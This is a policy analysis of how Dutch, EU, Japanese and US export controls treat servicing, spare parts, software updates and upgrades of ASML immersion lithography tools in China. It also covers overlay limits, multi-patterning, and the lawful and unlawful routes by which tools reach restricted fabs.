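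Member states can extend Article 8 to unlisted items and to cases where the provider merely has grounds for suspicion, but only for the same three uses. Article 9 gives them a broader power to restrict exports of "dual-use items" (goods, software and technology) for reasons of public security, but it does not mention assistance. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2024), the Dutch government said its minister cannot impose a ban or licence requirement unless the regulation allows it. On this reading, the Netherlands would need a change in EU law, or some other legal basis, before it could require a licence for ordinary repair work itself.

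Oddly, the wording makes the applicable rule depend on how information is delivered. A Dutch engineer who explains a listed repair technique to a Chinese customer by telephone is exporting technology, as she is if she carries a manual in her luggage. If she explains the technique in person at the fab, she appears to be providing technical assistance, which needs a licence only in the weapons-related cases.

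### Which tools need a Dutch licence

The Netherlands used Article 9 to create its own list in 2023, before the EU had agreed on one. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, took effect on 1 September that year. It requires a licence to export listed chipmaking tools from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU. The list includes certain deposition tools and EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect EUV masks.

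For lithography tools with light of 193 nanometres or longer, the rule sets two tests. The first is that resolution, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.25, must be 45 nanometres or less. An immersion tool with an NA of 1.35 meets this test, with a resolution of about 36 nanometres, but a tool without the water film and with an NA of 0.93 fails it, at about 52. The second test is overlay between layers printed on the same machine, which had to be 1.50 nanometres or less. That limit covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models, but not the older NXT:1970i and 1980i.

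In September 2024, an amendment published in the Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added immersion tools with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres to the Dutch export controls. This brought in two ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, according to the news site Evertiq. Until then, ASML had applied to Washington for licences to ship them. ASML called the change largely administrative and expected no effect on revenue, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The Dutch government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge applications case by case and that the measure was not an export ban.

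The Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) announced the next extension in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added measurement and inspection tools, as well as equipment that can raise the output of a listed lithography tool by at least 1 per cent. The latter is important after delivery because a fab might buy such equipment for a machine it already has.

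In November 2025 the most accurate immersion tools, those with overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, moved from the Dutch list to Annex I. The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch list, as did the 1 per cent rule, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). As a result, Article 8 now applies to work on the newer models if a weapons use is involved, but it applies to work on the 1970i and 1980i only with a national extension.

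### What the Dutch licence covers after delivery

Spare parts are the clearest case, because the Dutch list includes parts and accessories "specially designed" for the listed tools. A replacement wafer stage for a 1980i therefore needs a licence even if the machine has been in China since 2021, but a standard pump or cable does not. Parts that fit both listed and unlisted machines are harder to classify because the regulation has no separate test for them.

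The Dutch national list applies only to exports from the Netherlands. If Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, shipped a part for a 1980i directly from Germany, the Dutch licence requirement would not apply automatically. But German authorities could require a licence under Article 10 of the EU regulation by informing Zeiss of a public-security concern.

Software specially designed for the development, production or use of a listed tool needs a licence, and this can include an update. The September 2024 rule did not mention servicing, but within weeks the Dutch government clarified that it covered spare parts and software updates for restricted equipment, according to the news site Domino Theory. The government can still grant licences, and many forms of help do not need one, so the site went too far in concluding that the controls would prevent China from continuing to make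 advanced chips on its immersion machines.

Separate entries cover technology "required" for a listed tool's development, production or use. But the Staatscourant text applies the general notes in Annex I, one of which exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are not controlled or whose export a government has authorised. Another note, on software, exempts the minimum code needed for the same purposes, but only for items whose export a government has authorised.

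It is unclear how these notes apply to a 1980i that left the Netherlands in 2021. It was not on the Dutch list then, but it is now, and no Dutch licence was issued for it. Repair information might still qualify as technology for uncontrolled goods if the machine's status is judged at the date of export. Software updates seem not to qualify, because the software note requires an authorised export. A newer machine with a licence could therefore get a basic update more easily than an older one that never needed a licence.

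The move to the EU list may also have weakened the rule on technical information for the best immersion tools. The Dutch entry covered technology for the use of these tools, while the EU entry that replaced it, 3E001, has traditionally covered only technology for development and production. The Dutch government said the move did not change the scope of the controlled products, so officials presumably do not think it weakened the rule. But an exporter could argue from the wording that a repair manual is no longer covered.

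None of the Dutch entries covers labour. An engineer who recalibrates a 1980i without supplying a listed part, program or document exports nothing on the list. In June 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that "all equipment, components and technology" explicitly covered by the rules needed a licence, but did not mention service work.

Dutch law has a category for servicing work, called technical assistance. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2011) listed it as one of three services that the proposed law on strategic services would cover, along with electronic transfers and brokering. The Dutch government's *Strategic Services Act* (2024) bans assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, and assistance with military goods for users in countries under an arms embargo. These bans apply to Dutch citizens and residents abroad, much as the American rules apply to US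 persons. The Netherlands already has a model for controlling its engineers' work abroad, but has not applied it to ordinary chipmaking.

Parliament has since amended the act to deal with electronic transfers. In the text from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the new paragraph lets the minister ban transfers of unlisted software and technology, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security. The government had argued that it could already control such transfers, but said the amendment would let it act against companies that ignored a licence requirement. The amendment improves enforcement against unlicensed downloads but does not change how the act treats visits by engineers.

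### How much control a licence gives

An application for a Dutch export licence must name the recipient and end user, and officials can ask for the contract and a statement about the end use. They can attach conditions to a licence and revoke it for reasons of national foreign or security policy. Around the start of 2024 the government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship two whole machines, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, to China. RTTNews reported that this followed a request from the Biden administration. The government can also revoke a licence for spare parts on the same grounds.

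EU export licences normally last up to two years, so a supplier that relies on them to ship parts must keep renewing them. Each renewal lets the Dutch government reconsider support for a particular fab, and it could refuse without writing a new rule.

Each of these licences probably covers many deliveries. When the Netherlands extended its controls to the 1970i and 1980i, it expected nine applications at first and then about five a year. China has so many of these machines, and parts are so often needed within a day, that five applications a year cannot mean one for every shipment. EU law allows an individual licence to cover several items for one user, and a global licence to cover a category of items for several users. The strictness of Dutch control therefore depends heavily on the terms of a small number of licences, which outsiders do not see.

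Dutch controls are weaker for parts already in China. The EU regulation controls movement out of the Union and has no general equivalent of the American rule on transfers within a foreign country. Once a Dutch part is in China, the Dutch government depends on the conditions in the part's export licence, and there are none if the part didn't need a licence.

### Japan's separate rules for goods and technology

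Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to export listed goods. Article 25 requires permission to provide listed technology abroad, or to a non-resident inside Japan. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers both.

In July 2023, METI added 23 types of equipment: eleven kinds of deposition tool, four related to lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rule does not name China. Exporters can use simpler general licences for 42 countries and regions, but they need an individual licence for China.

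Japan's list therefore affects more stages of production than the Dutch list, which has drawn attention mostly for lithography. Nikon makes immersion lithography tools, but Tokyo Electron's deposition, etching and coating machines are at least as important to many Chinese fabs, because a fab with a working ASML tool still cannot finish a wafer if its coating machine is broken.

A spare part needs export permission if the goods list describes it. Unlisted goods can also need permission under Japan's catch-all controls, but these, like their European counterparts, concern weapons.

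Japanese law treats computer programs as technology, so a software update comes under Article 25. Repair manuals, instruction and training can also come under it, because the rules recognise technical assistance as one way of providing technology. An engineer who teaches a listed technique in person may therefore need the same permission as one who emails it. European rules, by contrast, treat a telephone call differently from a visit.

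METI defines "use" as the stages other than design and manufacture, and gives installation, maintenance and repair as examples. That is broader than the American definition, which requires all six listed activities together. But Japan's controls apply only to technology on its list, which has separate entries for different kinds of information and does not cover everything a service engineer might know.

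Japan also exempts the minimum technology that a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair exported goods. The exemption does not cover maintenance or repair technology that improves on what the supplier originally provided, or repair technology equivalent to design or manufacturing know-how. Japan therefore treats keeping a machine running differently from improving it, at least when it controls information. A repair that transfers no listed technology seems to need no permission, even if it returns an advanced machine to full production.

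### Washington's requests to its allies

American officials had noticed these gaps by early 2024. On 27 March Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said the United States was urging allies not to service "key components" of chipmaking tools in China. The Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan* reported that he excluded from this request less important work that Chinese companies could do themselves. American officials were still discussing with allies which equipment should be serviced.

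The distinction makes practical sense. If a fab can replace a filter on its own, forbidding ASML to do it costs ASML money and hardly slows the fab. Forbidding a repair that depends on ASML's tools and private knowledge would slow it more. But the boundary moves as Chinese engineers learn to do more repairs themselves. It is also difficult to write into law, because Dutch and Japanese lists classify items by technical features, not by whether the customer could manage without help.

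A US delegation that included Estevez was due to visit the Netherlands in April 2024. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, wrote that the Biden administration reportedly wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing sensitive tools that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took full effect. The US had also asked Japan in March to expand its equipment controls.

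The Dutch resisted at first. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued that if his company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what customers did with them. According to Domino Theory, reports that summer suggested that the United States might use its foreign direct product rule to overcome this resistance. The September rule and the later clarification on parts and updates gave Washington some of what it wanted by bringing important supplies under Dutch licensing. But The Hague did not order ASML to stop servicing older machines, and it kept control of the decisions.

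Japan's response was less visible. When Estevez made his request, Japanese companies were still maintaining tools they had sold before the controls. More than two years later, in June 2026, the technology site TechSpot reported that allied rules on servicing remained uneven and that American talks with the Netherlands and Japan had been inconclusive.

### The tool above the Dutch limit

In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about ASML's reported plan to ship the NXT:1965i to China, possibly from the fourth quarter. His main request was that the Netherlands treat the 1965i no more permissively than the more capable 1980i at any Chinese fab, according to the Select Committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

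The loophole Moolenaar describes is the upper overlay limit. The Dutch list covers immersion tools only up to an overlay of 2.40 nanometres, so a slightly less accurate tool needs no Dutch licence. He also wanted BIS to remove the upper limit from its own control entry and to use the foreign direct product rule if the Dutch did not act.

He warned that the shipments would materially speed up China's production of AI chips. Their effect would depend partly on how fabs use the machine. ASML has marketed the model for volume production below 20 nanometres, but poorer overlay is a handicap in multi-patterning, where each exposure must line up with the one before.

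The limit also affects servicing. The Dutch entries for parts, software and technology refer back to the listed machines, so if a machine is above the 2.40-nanometre limit, anything designed only for that machine is not listed either. ASML could generally sell a 1965i and support it for years without the licences it would need for a 1980i.

The most recent published change to the Dutch list appears to be from November 2025, and it left the limit in place. The Dutch government has objected to Washington setting the terms. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said of the MATCH Act that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

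### One tool under three laws

To compare the three systems on a single machine, suppose a Chinese-owned advanced fab that is not on the Entity List has had an immersion tool of the 1980i's class since 2021. Each column shows what a country's law requires when the part, program, information or engineer comes from that country. For Japan, the tool could be a comparable Nikon machine, since BIS recorded in 2024 that Japan also controlled this class of tool.

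| Part of the job | United States | Netherlands and EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare part | Licence for any American part, with a presumption of denial | Licence if specially designed for the tool, decided case by case | Licence if the goods list describes it |
| Software update | Licence for any American software | Licence if specially designed for the tool's use; the repair exemption seems not to apply | Licence if on the technology list, unless an exemption applies |
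| Repair information | Licence for any American technology | Licence if required for the tool's use; the repair exemption may apply | Licence if on the technology list, unless an exemption applies |
| Labour alone | Licence for US companies and for Americans whom the fab employs, but not for Americans on an allied toolmaker's staff | No licence except in weapons-related cases | Apparently none if the engineer passes on no listed technology |
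| Part already in China | Licence if its user or use changes | Depends on conditions in the original licence | Depends on conditions in the original licence |

American law is stricter at this fab because it depends on what the fab makes, so it covers even ordinary parts that Dutch law does not control. Dutch law can be stricter at a fab that makes only mature chips. Many American parts can go there without a licence, but a part specially designed for a 1980i still needs one to leave the Netherlands, because the Dutch rule depends on the machine.

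## How are older tools upgraded beyond what was sold?

A fab can make finer chips with an older lithography tool either by using it differently, mainly by printing a layer in several exposures, or by installing better parts and software. Writers on export controls often call both "upgrading", but only the second alters the tool, and there is much less evidence for it.

### Why several exposures need good alignment

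An immersion tool cannot print features smaller than about 38 nanometres in a single exposure, according to *Litho World & Commerce* (Graphien, 2023), a ChinaTalk newsletter article by a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry. Multi-patterning gets around this limit by splitting one layer's pattern between two or more masks. With two masks, the first exposure prints every other line and the second prints the lines in between, so the finished lines are about half as far apart as those from either exposure alone.

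When one exposure prints all the lines in a layer, the mask fixes the distance between them, and an alignment error moves them all together. With two exposures, the distance depends on where the second pattern lands. If the finished lines and gaps are each meant to be 19 nanometres wide, and the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps will alternate between 16 and 22 nanometres. A large enough error can join two wires that should be separate, or leave a connection from the layer above touching the wrong wire. Overlay error, which older chips tolerate fairly easily, therefore limits what a fab can do with multi-patterning.

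Fabs can also work around poor overlay by sending a wafer back to the same machine for each critical exposure. Manufacturers usually let a wafer pass through any of several matched machines so that production can continue if one stops, but errors between matched machines are nearly twice as large as errors on a single machine. On Graphien's figures, a fab that kept each wafer on the same tool, with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres, could align its patterns better than one that moved wafers between tools rated at 1.5 nanometres, where the error would approach 3.

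The fab can also take more measurements, or strip off a misaligned pattern before etching and reprint it. Each remedy uses machine time. If a fab had to reprint 30 per cent of its exposures, it would need about 30 per cent more lithography tools for the same output. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that Chinese fabs already use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

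Some methods reduce the need for alignment. In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and uses the film as the pattern for the next set. The film's thickness sets the spacing, though later exposures that trim the lines still have to be aligned. These methods depend more on deposition and etching tools, many of them older types, so the methods are hard to control through limits on lithography.

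An overlay limit also hardly restricts makers of NAND flash memory, because they increase capacity by stacking more layers rather than by shrinking features.

### The two overlay limits

The United States and the Netherlands use the same two figures for overlay on a single machine, 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Single-machine overlay is better than the overlay most fabs achieve in daily production.

The first US rule, issued by BIS in October 2022, controlled tools with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and set no overlay limit. It told exporters to calculate resolution with a k₁ of 0.35, which gives an immersion tool a resolution of about 50 nanometres, so the rule covered none of them. In October 2023 BIS lowered k₁ to 0.25, the value the Dutch had chosen, and added the overlay limits. Every modern immersion tool now falls within the resolution threshold, so how strictly the law treats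 one depends on its overlay.

ASML cut overlay error from 3 nanometres on the NXT:1950i, introduced in 2010, to 1.4 on the 2000i and 1 on the 2050i, according to Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. The US entries below come from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as it stood in August 2026.

| Single-machine overlay | ASML models | US control list | Dutch and EU lists |
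|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 3B001 | EU list |
| Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i, 1980i | 3B993 | Dutch national list |
| Above 2.40 nm | NXT:1950i, 1965i | 3B991, which by itself requires no licence for China | Not listed |

Under American law, a tool in the first row that is subject to the EAR needs a licence for any buyer in China, while controls on tools in the second row depend more on who the buyer is. A fab that improved a 1980i from just above 1.50 nanometres to just below it would therefore have a machine that an exporter would have needed a licence to send to any Chinese buyer.

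The limits are also a somewhat arbitrary guide to what a fab can make. Graphien notes that chipmakers used the 1980i for 10-nanometre logic chips, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were evidence that the tool could do more. He expected the 2.40-nanometre limit to block 7- and 10-nanometre logic at the fabs it covered, but not 14-nanometre logic, which needs only two exposures for its hardest layers.

### An illustrative calculation

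The following example uses simplified assumptions to show what the gap between the two limits could mean. Suppose a fab prints one layer in two exposures and aligns each of them to the same earlier layer. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

Combined error = √(e₁² + e₂²)

On a tool with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres, the combined error is √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 nanometres. On a 1.5-nanometre tool it is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1.

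To estimate the effect on yield (the share of chips that work), suppose also that errors are normally distributed and that 99.7 per cent of them fall within these figures. Suppose too that a chip has twelve such layers and fails if any one of them is out of line by more than the design allows.

| Misalignment the design allows | Chips that survive on the 2.4 nm tool | Chips that survive on the 1.5 nm tool |
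|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | About 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 nm | About 38% | About 95% |

Using the worse tool loses the fab about one chip in eleven with the looser design, but most of its output with the tighter design. A small improvement in overlay therefore helps a fab making older chips only a little, but greatly helps one working near the limits of its machines.

Real yields would differ because a chip has many points that must line up, errors vary across the wafer, and engineers measure and correct some of those errors. Dust and faults in other steps also destroy chips, even when the alignment is good.

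### What Chinese fabs have reportedly done

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese chipmakers have learned to "enhance" older immersion tools. The paper is referring to multi-patterning and does not mention fabs fitting better parts to their machines.

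According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), Reuters found that former ASML engineers working under false names built a Chinese prototype of an EUV tool, using parts from older ASML machines. If so, people in China have both ASML components and the skill to work with them, but this is not evidence that fabs have improved the tools on their production lines.

That claim comes from a Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists under 19 December 2025, the same day as the CNAS analysis. According to Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that fabs making advanced smartphone and AI chips had improved the performance of their ASML immersion tools. The fabs bought components abroad on the secondary market, and engineers from other companies installed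 them on site.

The components reportedly included wafer stages, lenses and sensors. The stage holds the wafer and moves it beneath the lens, so its accuracy affects where each pattern lands. Sensors measure the position of the wafer and of the pattern already on it. Better versions of these parts can improve overlay without changing the tool's wavelength or numerical aperture, so the report is technically plausible.

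Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some parts came from dismantled tools outside China, that the installers included former lithography specialists, and that SMIC was one of the companies involved. Fudzilla is more cautious, saying that SMIC and Huawei both run 7-nanometre lines on older ASML tools but that it was unclear whether both had obtained the full set of upgrades. Both sites were retelling the same article, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation.

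ASML told the Financial Times that it obeys the law and does not support upgrades that let customers "improve performance levels beyond what is permitted by law". This statement covers ASML's own conduct and leaves open whether other companies have done such upgrades.

Neither site gives the number of machines changed, their overlay before and after, or the extra chips they produced. Without these figures, the importance of the upgrades cannot be judged. The analysis company TechInsights found that SMIC had pushed multi-patterning beyond its 7-nanometre process, and said Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor was made with China's most advanced process so far. But a better chip could come from better use of unchanged machines, or from the 2050i and 2100i tools that, according to Fudzilla, China's newest lines already use.

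Fedasiuk and Torres write that ASML's machines "were shipped legally and then upgraded", but their explanation again relies mainly on multi-patterning. They also mention a tool designed for 28-nanometre chips that SMIC had been testing for 7-nanometre ones. This appears to be the machine that CNAS attributes to the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng. If so, it is not an upgraded ASML tool.

Based on the reporting, some Chinese fabs have probably fitted better components to older ASML tools with outside help. There is much stronger evidence that they use multi-patterning, which requires no change to the machine and explains most of what is publicly known about their progress.

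It is also hard to tell an upgrade from a repair. Stages and sensors wear out, and replacing them can restore accuracy the machine has lost. A fab that replaced a worn stage with a newer model might repair and upgrade the machine at once.

### What the law classifies

An exporter classifies a tool by its characteristics when it leaves the country. If a 1980i had an overlay above 1.50 nanometres at export, later work that brings it below 1.50 does not make the original export unlawful. Neither the American nor the Dutch control list contains a general ban on owning an upgraded machine.

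If the owner of an upgraded tool subject to the EAR sells it to another Chinese fab, the owner must classify it in its upgraded state. The owner of a Dutch tool outside the EAR has no such duty, because EU law does not regulate transfers inside China. In either case, a fab that keeps its upgraded tool does not have to reclassify it.

Software makes it harder to define when a tool is classified. In 2023 Graphien predicted that ASML might meet the new overlay limits by shipping the same hardware with software that limited its performance. If the rules were relaxed, or the machine went to another buyer, ASML could then restore the better overlay without replacing any parts. Graphien did not report that ASML had done this. The control lists refer to a tool's "maximum" overlay value, but do not specify whether that means the best the hardware could achieve or the best the machine can achieve as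 delivered. Under the first reading, such a tool would have been controlled from the start.

The law does not control the improvement itself, so an upgrade can break the law only if it uses something the law does control, such as a part, a program or an engineer's work.

BIS tried to deal with this in December 2024 by adding entries for products that improve lithography tools. One covers equipment designed to raise the output of a listed tool by more than 1 per cent, and another covers software that does the same. For a machine that processes 275 wafers an hour, 1 per cent is fewer than three wafers an hour. The Dutch list has a similar entry for equipment, but the version in the Staatscourant has no separate entry for software that raises output. Such a program may still need a Dutch licence as software specially designed for the use of a listed tool.

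Read literally, the American entries on overlay do not cover a wafer stage that improves only overlay, even though the reported upgrades were meant to improve overlay. Under the text in the eCFR, a product must both reduce the tool's minimum feature size and bring its overlay down to the controlled level. But BIS calculates feature size from wavelength, numerical aperture and a fixed k₁, and a better stage changes none of these. BIS might answer that "feature size" here means what the fab can actually print, but that is not how the list defines it elsewhere.

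Other entries partly fill this gap. The American list covers components "specially designed" for controlled tools, so a stage developed for the 2000i is probably a controlled component even if it does not count as an upgrade product. A stage made for the 1980i would fall under the less strict entry for that machine.

The Dutch list has no entry for overlay upgrades, so under that list a better stage needs a licence only if it counts as a specially designed part.

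### Upgrades by the maker

ASML has the parts, software and test data needed to improve a tool, and is also the company governments can control most easily. According to Fudzilla, current rules let it maintain machines in China but bar it from improving their overlay or raising their output by more than 1 per cent.

The limit on output matches the published entries, but there is no simple published ban on improving overlay. In practice, the ban probably depends on the licences ASML needs for specially designed parts and software. The unpublished conditions of those licences might, for example, allow a part to be used only to replace one of the same type.

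The Dutch entries do not cover labour, so an ASML engineer could also improve a 1980i's overlay by adjustment alone without a licence. The gain depends on how well the machine was set up before. A tool already working at its specification would usually need new hardware or software to improve much more.

The Dutch licence requirement for the 1980i began in September 2024, so machines exported before then have no Dutch licence conditions restricting later changes. Newer models exported under licence may have such conditions, but a government could enforce them only if it found out that the owner had broken them.

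### Upgrades by an independent firm

An independent firm can be much harder to control. If it is outside the Netherlands and gets its parts elsewhere, Dutch export law generally does not apply unless an earlier licence restricted resale. Its engineers may have learned their trade at ASML, but using that experience does not count as an export, and the American control on people applies only to US persons.

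American law may still cover the parts. Suppose a dealer removes a wafer stage from a 2000i in a country outside the Netherlands and sells it to an advanced Chinese fab for use in a 1980i. The stage is probably specially designed for a controlled tool, and if it contains a chip made with American technology, a foreign direct product rule could make it subject to the EAR. The dealer would then need an American licence unless BIS had exempted exports from that country. BIS exempts exports from the Netherlands, so ASML could ship the same part from there with only a Dutch licence.

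Some parts that look lawful to sell are unlawful to sell to an advanced fab. The American rule on these fabs covers even a US-origin cable if the seller knows how it will be used. The rule applies whether the cable repairs the tool or improves it.

The seller's knowledge is often the weak point. An order for a stage that does not match the machine the buyer owns is good evidence of a planned upgrade. But it is not proof that the buyer makes advanced chips, and the American end-use rule depends on the chips. A dealer who sells to another dealer may know even less. (How such parts reach restricted fabs belongs to the next section.)

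An independent upgrader in China might also fall under the US rule on Chinese toolmakers. That rule does not normally cover repair, but the EAR's definition of production includes integration and assembly, so BIS could argue that a firm that turns a 1980i into a more capable machine is producing equipment. The argument is stronger for a workshop that rebuilds tools or makes new stages than for a contractor who fits one replacement part.

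### Upgrades by the fab itself

A fab that uses its own engineers doesn't need an outside service company, and if it already has all the parts in stock, there may be no new sale to license. It then matters how the fab acquired the parts and what it told the seller.

If the fab bought American components for mature production and then used them to upgrade a tool that makes advanced chips, it may need a licence under the EAR for the change of end use. If it planned the upgrade from the start but described the parts as spares for mature production, it might also have made a false statement to obtain them. A Dutch part outside the EAR raises neither problem under American law, but misleading Dutch officials about its use could break Dutch law.

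The fab may also improve its results using only equipment it already has, by sending critical wafers back to the same machine, measuring them more often or slowing the tool down. Neither the upgrade entries nor the controls on parts cover these practices, though the end-use rules might still prevent suppliers from supporting an advanced line.

CNAS suggests a broader legal route for stopping work on these machines. It argues that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some tools in violation of American controls and made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei. Under the EAR, this argument would rest on General Prohibition Ten, which applies to upgrades as well as repairs. An investigator would have to connect the violation to a particular machine or component.

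## How do parts, tools and service work reach restricted fabs?

Much of the foreign equipment and help that reaches restricted Chinese fabs gets there lawfully, so a foreign tool in one of these fabs is not in itself evidence of smuggling. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in October 2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold about $4.2 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that were already on US restricted lists. Most of these sales needed no American permission. The best-documented illegal shipments, which Applied Materials made to SMIC through South Korea, were worth about $126 million, though nobody knows how much illegal trade has gone undiscovered.

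Each route depends on a particular feature of the law.

| Route | What makes it possible | When it is lawful and when it is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted affiliate or new company buys | The Entity List works by name | Usually lawful if the company buys for itself; a breach if it is a front for a listed one |
| A tool goes to a permitted fab near a restricted one | The rules can treat neighbouring buildings separately | Lawful while the tool does permitted work; often a breach if an American tool moves or changes use without a licence |
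| Goods pass through a third country | Some foreign-made goods are outside the EAR | A breach if the goods are still American and need a licence; can be lawful if they are really foreign-made |
| Used tools and parts change hands | Dutch and Japanese controls rarely follow goods through later sales | A breach for American goods that need a licence; often lawful for Dutch or Japanese goods already in China |
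| Independent firms or former employees do the servicing | Labour is not an item | Mostly lawful for people who are not US persons |

### Buyers that are not on the list

After BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. BIS mentioned these shipments in passing, and its charges concerned others.

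An unlisted company may generally buy for its own use even if a listed company owns it, but it may not buy on the listed company's behalf. Kharon, which sells data for sanctions checks, quotes BIS guidance that a company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one would probably break the law. A seller may find it hard to tell the two kinds of purchase apart, because the orders look the same and the difference appears only after delivery.

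When BIS identifies a front company, it can list it too. In September 2025 it listed two Chinese companies that it accused of supplying American chipmaking tools to SMIC, according to Techovedas' *SMIC in the Crosshairs*. Listing makes it harder for them to buy again, but it does not recover the tools, and another intermediary can take their place.

New fabs are harder to restrict because they can buy a lot of equipment before the US government determines whom they work for. In October 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the Commerce Department about three companies, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which they said appeared to belong to a secret Huawei chip network. None was then on the Entity List. BIS added them that December, but the listing did not make earlier sales unlawful, and the tools stayed in the fabs.

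According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the share of the American toolmaker Lam Research's China revenue that came from companies already restricted when they bought fell from 29 per cent in 2023 to 7 per cent in 2024. The share from all companies restricted by February 2025, whenever they had bought, rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The difference between the two shares is the revenue from companies that bought before they were restricted, which rose from about 10 to about 52 per cent of the total.

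The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales to companies standing in for its restricted customers. But a new fab has to buy nearly all its tools within a few years, so Lam's sales to these companies would have jumped whether or not Huawei was behind them. The sales figures therefore don't show whether the companies were buying for someone else.

### Which of the $38 billion in sales were lawful?

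The committee collected data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on these companies' products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. This spending made up 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue, and most of it came from state-owned enterprises.

The committee did not look for illegal sales, and it said it was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. This is easy to miss because the committee calls many of the buyers "restricted", a word it uses for companies on any of three American lists and for their known affiliates. Only one of these lists, the Entity List, imposes export licence requirements. The Treasury's list restricts investment, and the Pentagon's list identifies companies that the Pentagon connects with the Chinese military.

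About $5 billion of the $38 billion came from companies that were restricted when they bought. ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and the three American companies together $786 million. The other 87 per cent, about $33 billion, came from buyers that were not restricted at the time. An American company could legally sell to them without a licence unless the tool was under a countrywide control or the company knew that the fab made advanced chips.

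Sales to listed companies could also be lawful, because BIS granted many licences. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and had either returned the rest without a decision or not yet decided them. Another toolmaker applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and refused five. ASML and Tokyo Electron usually needed no American licence, but they did need Dutch or Japanese ones for equipment on those countries' control lists.

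Most of the $38 billion in sales was probably lawful, but the committee's data are not enough to show that all of it was. The 2022 figures probably include some of Applied Materials' illegal shipments to SMIC, which continued until June of that year.

The total also includes servicing, but the committee gives no separate figure for it. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, and BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. The committee concludes that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet these fabs' full maintenance needs. A simpler explanation is that some of the parts were American and needed an American licence.

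McGuire (2025) told a House committee that Dutch and Japanese rules still let advanced Chinese fabs get tools, components and servicing from allied companies. The most important route for service work may therefore be the manufacturers' own engineers, working openly.

### The half-ownership rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to cover unlisted subsidiaries with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Before that, BIS had to list each subsidiary by name.

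The rule adds the listed owners' shares together, so if one listed company owns 35 per cent of a firm and another owns 15 per cent, the rule covers the firm. Kharon explains that the calculation starts again at each level. If the firm owns half of a second company, the rule therefore covers that company too, even though the listed companies' indirect stake in it is only 25 per cent. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of the buyer must find out how much, and must get a licence if it cannot find out.

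The Affiliates Rule covers ownership but not control. It applies only to companies below the listed one, which leaves out the listed company's parent and sister companies. This is a serious limit for the network described by the House Select Committee on the CCP, in which a single Shenzhen state investment company owns three fab operators, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei. BIS listed Pengxinwei in December 2022 but left the other two off for two more years. The rule would not have covered them in the meantime unless BIS had also listed their parent. The committee therefore wants a lower threshold for Chinese chipmakers, so that restrictions on a listed fab automatically cover any affiliate.

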